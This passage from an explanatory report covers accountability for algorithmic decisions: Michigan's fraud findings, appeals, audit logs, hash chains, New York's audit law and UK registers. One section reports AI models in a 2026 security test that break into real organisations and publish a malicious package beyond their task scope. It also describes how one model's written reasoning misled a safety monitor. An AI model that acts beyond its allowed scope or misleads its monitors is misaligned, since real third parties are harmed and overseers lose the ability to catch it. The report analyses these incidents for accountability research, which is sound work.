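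People could appeal, but many learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline had passed. Workers and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and in a settlement in early 2017 the agency agreed to review its fraud findings. The review covered 62,784 cases up to August 2015.

| How the agency decided | Cases | Wrong findings of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
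| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

These are true error rates because the agency reviewed the cases of people who had never appealed as well as those who had. An earlier and more widely quoted figure of 93 per cent came from the first 22,427 automated cases it reviewed. The lower rate in cases with human involvement does not prove that staff caught half the errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. But an error rate of 44 per cent is far too high for findings of fraud, whether staff or software made them.

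Refunds came to about US$21 million by August 2017. People whose money the state had seized also sought compensation for the harm through a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which they brought in September 2015. The agency argued that they had sued too late and that the state could not owe damages for violating their constitutional right to a fair procedure. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument for at least some plaintiffs in 2019 and the second in 2022. In October 2022, nine years after it started using the software, the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

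The settlement would come to about US$450 for each of the roughly 44,000 wrong findings of fraud, but it covered only the fraction of accused people who had lost money and met the conditions of the claim. Someone who successfully contested the accusation before the state took any money could have spent months worrying and received nothing, like the people under Robodebt who never paid the debts they were told they owed.

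### Who appeals and who does not

Studies of ordinary administrative decisions suggest that people who do not appeal are often dissatisfied with the decision and have grounds to challenge it. Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday, in *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), interviewed homeless people who had a right to an internal review after two English councils refused them housing. Some did not know about the right, although the decision letters mentioned it. Others thought the council would back its own staff, or were too worn out by the application to start again. Some believed the official had merely applied the rules, so there was nothing to argue about. This belief may be more common when people learn that a computer made the decision.

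People who appeal can also differ systematically from those who don't. *The Assessment Gap* (2022), by the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard, examines property tax in the United States, where officials use statistical models to estimate home values. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely to appeal against a valuation and less likely to win if they did, and they received smaller reductions when they won. Appeals therefore made an existing inequality slightly worse, even though they were open to everyone.

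Older people who need care at home face additional obstacles. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that a complaints process puts too much of the burden on people who are vulnerable, have lived through trauma or institutionalisation, or lack the confidence to deal with officials. Some people withdraw from services altogether because of the cost and complexity, so they would not appear in statistics on reviews. She also cites a survey with 2,451 responses from residents of retirement villages, many of whom were confused about eligibility, services and costs. These residents are probably better off and better connected than many other applicants, who may be even more confused.

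Reviews may also come too late for the people with the greatest need. An applicant with a rapidly progressing illness who receives too small a budget may die during a six-month wait for a review, so the review figures are likely to leave out some of the tool's most harmful errors.

People are more likely to obtain a remedy when they have practical help. *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn, 1989) found that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a British social security appeal from 30 to 48 per cent. The finding is old, but few changes since then have made appeals simpler. According to Liao, Australia's Older Persons Advocacy Network wants independent advocates to take part in the new escalation route for the same reason.

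### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They considered the fairest option to be a human review in which they could take part, partly because they thought a person was more likely to understand their situation and partly because they expected a better result.

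Being able to contest a decision may matter more than having a person involved in making it. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants an imaginary loan application and varied whether the algorithm's decision came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. People rated the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision, but the study found no evidence that human oversight affected their ratings. This is more consistent with the British approach of giving people a right to challenge decisions than with a rule that an official must sign every one.

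Both studies measured what people thought of a process in an imaginary case. They do not show that human reviewers reach more accurate decisions, and the experiments on human review give reasons to doubt that they do. Relying on such ratings is also risky, because an agency could add a polite telephone call to its review process and see satisfaction rise without reducing its share of wrong decisions.

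### Reopening cases that nobody appealed

If few people appeal, most people wronged by an algorithm will get a remedy only if somebody else reopens their cases. Courts can do this through group claims, as they did for Robodebt. Group claims suit software particularly well because the same rule has usually affected everyone in the group, so the court has to examine it only once.

Such a claim can also protect people while the court is deciding, as one did in Idaho. The state used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some of them sued when the state cut their budgets. A federal court barred cuts for the whole group, about 4,000 people, while the case continued. In 2016 the judge held in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to fair procedure. The state had to replace it, which helped future applicants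 too. This is probably the closest precedent for a challenge to the Australian tool, although Australian law has no direct equivalent of that right.

Group claims are limited because they need lawyers willing to spend years on a case, and lawyers will choose cases with enough money to recover. People who received too little home care lost services, which are harder to value than a debt someone has paid.

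An ombudsman can investigate a whole system after a single complaint. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* describes a complaint from a man known as Mr D about how the Department of Home Affairs handled protection visas for his family. After investigating, the Ombudsman recommended that the department review its safeguards for automated decisions, and considered the lesson relevant across the public service. The complainant pays nothing, and other people affected do not have to come forward. But an ombudsman can only recommend, and the department that runs the aged-care tool was free to note his advice and do something narrower.

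Income apportionment shows how much this limit matters, because the government still decided the remedy after two investigations and a tribunal ruling had exposed the problem. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* explains that from about 2003 until December 2020, Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, unlawfully divided people's earnings between fortnights. The Ombudsman investigated twice in 2023, first the lawfulness of the practice and then how the agencies were dealing with the affected debts. In August 2024 a tribunal ruled on how to recalculate such a debt. Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* reports that the responsible department then announced it would instead review debts according to its own interpretation of the law. In late 2025 Parliament retrospectively made the old method lawful and set up a scheme offering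 people up to A$600.

Automatic review avoids most of these difficulties because the institution has to look for everyone affected. Michigan's review identified tens of thousands of wrong findings that individual appeals had not corrected, although it took a lawsuit to bring about the review. The bill that passed the Australian Senate is weaker in this respect because people would still have to ask for reassessment. It would give that right to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm got their case wrong.

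The Australian department could do better with little extra work, because its tool follows fixed rules. Suppose the independent review finds that the algorithm gives too little weight to falls. The department could correct that rule and run the new version on the stored answers of everyone assessed so far. If this moved 9,000 of 180,000 people to a higher classification, the department could raise their budgets without waiting for requests, and reimburse families for care they had bought in the meantime. Anyone moved to a lower classification could keep their present budget until an assessor had seen them.

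Running the new version would not help people whose recorded answers were wrong, such as a man who was ashamed to admit that he couldn't manage the stairs and told the assessor that he could. The department could find some of them by asking assessors to record every result they disagree with, even while they have no power to change it. It could then reassess those people first, along with a random sample of the others.

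## Can logs and audits show who was responsible?

A department can run a corrected rule on stored answers without knowing who made the mistake in the old one. Finding out who was responsible takes more evidence, and one organisation may not hold all of it.

### What an investigator has to reconstruct

Suppose a tribunal appoints an investigator to find out who was responsible for suspending the tenant's subsidy. She has to establish six things.

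| To establish | Where the evidence is | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The manager's message to the agent and the vendor's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for suspensions |
| The authority | The delegation record | Whether the agent had permission to stop payments |
| The data | The payroll record as it stood that day | Whether it included a date of birth |
| The system version | The vendor's release history | Whether an update introduced the fault |
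| The actions | The agent's log and the payment system's log | What the agent opened and changed, and in what order |
| The human approval | A log of the caseworker's screen | What she saw and for how long |

Any of these can change who is responsible. If the payroll record included a date of birth and the agent ignored it, the vendor is probably at fault. If the office had removed dates of birth to speed up the matching, the office is at fault. If the mismatches began after an update, the investigator has to ask who tested it. The data are easy to lose, because payroll records change every month and the office may keep only the latest version.

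Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share a task. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes two agents that read separate sets of data and a third that combines the results. In the housing office, the first two might have permission to read payroll data and tenancy files, although nobody had authorised the third to combine them. A log that listed each request separately would contain two permitted requests and no sign of a problem, so the log has to record which earlier results each agent used. Tallam reports early evidence from a company's AI platform that such failures arise in ordinary use, without any attacker.

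### How a hash chain reveals changes

The office and the vendor keep most of these records themselves, and either might want to change them after a complaint. A hash chain makes changes visible. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed the basic method in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). For each log entry, the software computes a hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

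hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so the function uses 0.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after somebody changes entry 2 |
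|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens payroll record 4417 | 52 | 52 |
| 2. Caseworker approves after 18 seconds (changed to 300) | 91 | 82 |
| 3. Payment system stops €600 | 73 | 10 |

For entry 2, for example, 7 × 52 + 18 = 382, which leaves a remainder of 91. Suppose a manager later changes 18 seconds to 300, so that the caseworker seems to have had five minutes. The entry now gives 82, which does not match the stored hash of 91. If the manager replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 3. She can also recompute entry 3's hash, and the false log will then be consistent throughout.

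To catch her, somebody outside the office needs a copy of the original final hash, 73. The office could send the latest hash to an auditor every evening without revealing anything about any tenant. Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing its hashes in *The New York Times* in 1995 so that outsiders would have copies.

The toy function has only 97 possible results, so the manager could look for a false entry that also gives 91, such as 115 seconds. A real function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which makes finding such an entry practically impossible.

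Hashes do not reveal events that nobody logged. If the software did not record how long the caseworker had the file open, or the agent stopped a payment through a connection that had no logging, every hash would still match. An entry that was wrong from the start also gets a valid hash. To find omissions, the investigator needs a second record that the office does not control. For example, if the bank's records list 200 payments stopped on Monday and the office's log lists 197 suspensions, three are missing from the log.

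### Auditing outputs, procedures and incidents

An auditor may look at a system's results over many cases, at how an organisation runs the system, or at a single event.

| | Output audit | Procedural audit | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often is the system wrong, and for whom? | Does the organisation have adequate procedures and follow them? | What happened here, and why? |
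| Who usually commissions it | The institution or vendor, sometimes because a law requires it | A regulator, a public audit office or the organisation's board | The organisation, a court or a government |
| Access needed | Inputs, outputs, and the right answers or people's sex and race | Policies, contracts, training records and staff | Original logs, the exact system version and witnesses |
| Example | Michigan's review of 62,784 fraud findings | The ICO's work on recruitment software | The royal commission on Robodebt |

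An audit of the housing agent's outputs might show that it mismatches 1 in 100 tenants, but not who should have noticed the errors. A procedural audit could establish that the office allowed 18 seconds for each file. Somebody would still have to investigate the tenant's case to find out whether that pace contributed to her suspension, and one case is little evidence of how often the same thing happens to others.

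*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs may miss faults and struggle to explain the ones they find. The paper recommends giving auditors access to the model's internal workings and to documents about its development.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was among the first places to require output audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

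The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men (20 per cent) and 120 of 800 women (15 per cent), the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may publish this result and keep using the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would not have tested Mobley's age claim against Workday.

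For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its hiring meets any of these conditions. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or believes, like many of the employers the ICO spoke to, that its recruiters make the decisions.

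*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, examined how New York City enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right department.

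Waiting for complaints was a poor method here, because a candidate who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected her. A city that wants employers to publish audits needs the power to inspect their hiring systems to find out which of them use such software.

### Public registers in the United Kingdom

People can at least use a register to find out which systems exist. Since 2024, British government departments have had to publish records of certain tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record describes what the tool does and how it contributes to decisions. It also names the team and senior role responsible for the tool and any outside supplier, which would make it easier for a tenant to find someone to answer for it.

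Departments were slow to comply. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that the register contained nine tools, none of them used in the welfare system, by the Home Office or by the police. As of 2025, an independent register run by the Public Law Project had recorded 55 government tools, including a Home Office tool for choosing which marriages to investigate as possible shams.

The official register is now the longer of the two, but comparing their totals is a poor way to judge what is still missing. The registers use different criteria, and the official one allows exemptions, for example for national security. Finding the gaps requires checking individual tools against contracts and replies to freedom of information requests.

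Even a complete register would not show which version of the system handled the tenant's case or who approved the suspension. The Public Law Project has begun studying what information people need to challenge an automated decision in court, at what stage they need it, and how much of it existing sources provide.

### How Anthropic reconstructed its 2026 incidents

AI companies that test their own models often keep far more detailed logs than a housing office would. Four incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are therefore a favourable test of what logs can establish. Anthropic was testing whether the models could break into computers, and in each exercise a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network.

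On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion had escaped from a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day staff had found three incidents, in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins, so without the logs they might never have learned who was responsible.

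The search had missed some runs with internet access. Staff discovered these in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January, so a detailed record of a break-in had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

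Several of the failures were human. Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the exercises, both believed the test machines had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic told the models they were offline and did not say which systems were off limits. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or monitored the tests closely enough to notice.

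Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies but did not explain who had misunderstood what. The evidence for that would be in contracts, emails and the history of the machines' settings, not in Claude's logs. An investigator at the housing office would have the same difficulty if the office and the vendor disagreed about who was supposed to block the agent's access to the payment system.

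But the misconfiguration explains only part of what the models did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to open an account on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model, by contrast, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

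Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The internet connection in that test was deliberate, so an accidental connection can't explain these actions.

Anthropic's view changed as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By 31 August it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

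In September Anthropic traced part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a choice by its staff. They had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. They released the second, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse, although it found no single root cause. Anthropic could use its records to trace part of the behaviour to a human decision, whereas Matthias's argument about learning machines would suggest looking no further than the model.

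### Testing causes by replaying the log

Investigators can replay an AI agent's run from an earlier point with one thing changed, which they cannot do with an employee. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent when three steps came in between.

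These results are evidence about the human failure as well as the model's. Anthropic had suggested in July that a clear statement of scope in the instructions would probably have prevented the break-ins. The replays suggest that such a statement matters, but they also raise the possibility that its effect would have worn off during a run of almost 1,900 actions.

A housing investigator could replay the tenant's case 100 times with her date of birth in the data and 100 times without it. If the agent chose the wrong payroll record in 2 runs with the date and in 60 without it, the office's decision to leave out dates of birth would explain much of the error. This works only if the vendor has kept the exact version of the model and the office has kept the data. Even then, the replay is approximate, because the investigator has to simulate how the other systems would have responded.

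### Is an agent's own account evidence?

An agent's own explanation is often the easiest record to read. Models like Claude write out their reasoning as they work, and a housing agent could add a note such as "identity confirmed" to every file. Anthropic's first account of the incidents relied heavily on such text. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic assumed the model believed it. In September Anthropic regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

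In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results that the model had received during the incident. They saw each result on its own, without the context, and judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

What the model wrote also had little connection with what it did. Researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real kept it from uploading the package by its original route.

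Questioning the model was not much more reliable. When researchers interrupted the run to ask the model whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of answers. This rose to 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

The written reasoning could mislead other software too. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself an AI model, on the records of the incident, and the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

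But such accounts are worth keeping. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than its newer methods.

An investigator can use the agent's text as a lead and check it against records that the agent did not write. If the housing agent wrote that it had skipped the date of birth, she should follow that up. But she should give little weight to a statement that it had checked the date unless the payroll system's log shows that the agent opened that field.

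### Who answered for the incidents

Anthropic answered in the sense of explaining itself. It notified the organisations it could reach, offered to help repair the damage, published one of the logs, and changed how it runs tests. Irregular began its own investigation. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with the engineering practice of blameless review, which encourages staff to report mistakes frankly by not looking for culprits. This helps prevent further incidents, but it leaves open how the two companies should share responsibility for this one. The July post does not mention compensation.

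According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later withdrew from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The episode is a reason not to leave the first account of an incident to the organisation that caused it, even when that organisation is unusually open.

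### What an outside reviewer could confirm

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents, with access to employees and a wide range of records. Three METR researchers had no such access when they reviewed a related question. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusion but could not check that evidence against the original logs.

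The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They could not confirm that the models were well aligned or that Anthropic would have noticed a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

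Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that they cannot check the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

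Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too socially close to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR's published disagreements are some evidence of independence, but the objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot compel it to hand over a record or change a practice. A forum in Bovens's sense needs some prospect of consequences, and any consequences for Anthropic depend mostly on embarrassment.

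Even a fully independent auditor needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could verify or disprove. A housing office could make its claims easy to check by stating, for example, that a caseworker spends at least five minutes on every suspension, rather than promising "appropriate oversight", which an auditor can do little to test.

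### How much should an institution log?

The main objection to logging everything is privacy. A complete log of the tenant's case would include her earnings, who lives with her, perhaps a letter about her health, and the length of every pause her caseworker made. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary.

The office could leave the payroll record out of the log and store only its hash. The hash would later prove which version the agent had used, if the office or the employer still had the record. For short items such as dates of birth, the software also has to add a secret random value before computing the hash. Otherwise anyone could work out the date by trying all of the about 36,500 dates in a century.

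Deleting logs early protects privacy but can also protect whoever was at fault. The EU's AI Act will require institutions that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, though this duty now starts only in December 2027 for systems such as the housing agent. Six months is short, since Anthropic took about that long or longer to find its January incident, and people may learn of a decision late, as many did in Michigan. It would be safer to keep the log of an adverse decision until the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over, and to let only a few people open it.

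Reading logs takes far more effort than storing them. Anthropic's final search picked out 9.2 million records for closer inspection. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours, or almost 90 working years, so the company had Claude review them. But an AI model may miss the same problems as the system it is checking, as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's reasoning did. The housing office has an easier task because it could keep full details of only the 200 proposed suspensions, have a person examine a random sample of them, and record much less about the 9,800 tenancies where nothing changed.

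The auditor's dependence on the office is harder to remove. If the office chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides which files to hand over, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the office, and the contract could bar the office from vetoing the findings. The auditor would still see only what the office had recorded, and an office that expected criticism might record very little.

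Courts can discourage that strategy by holding missing records against whoever should have kept them, much as the Product Liability Directive does when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. If the office could not show how long the caseworker had the tenant's file open, the tribunal would presume that she had too little time to check it unless the office proved otherwise.
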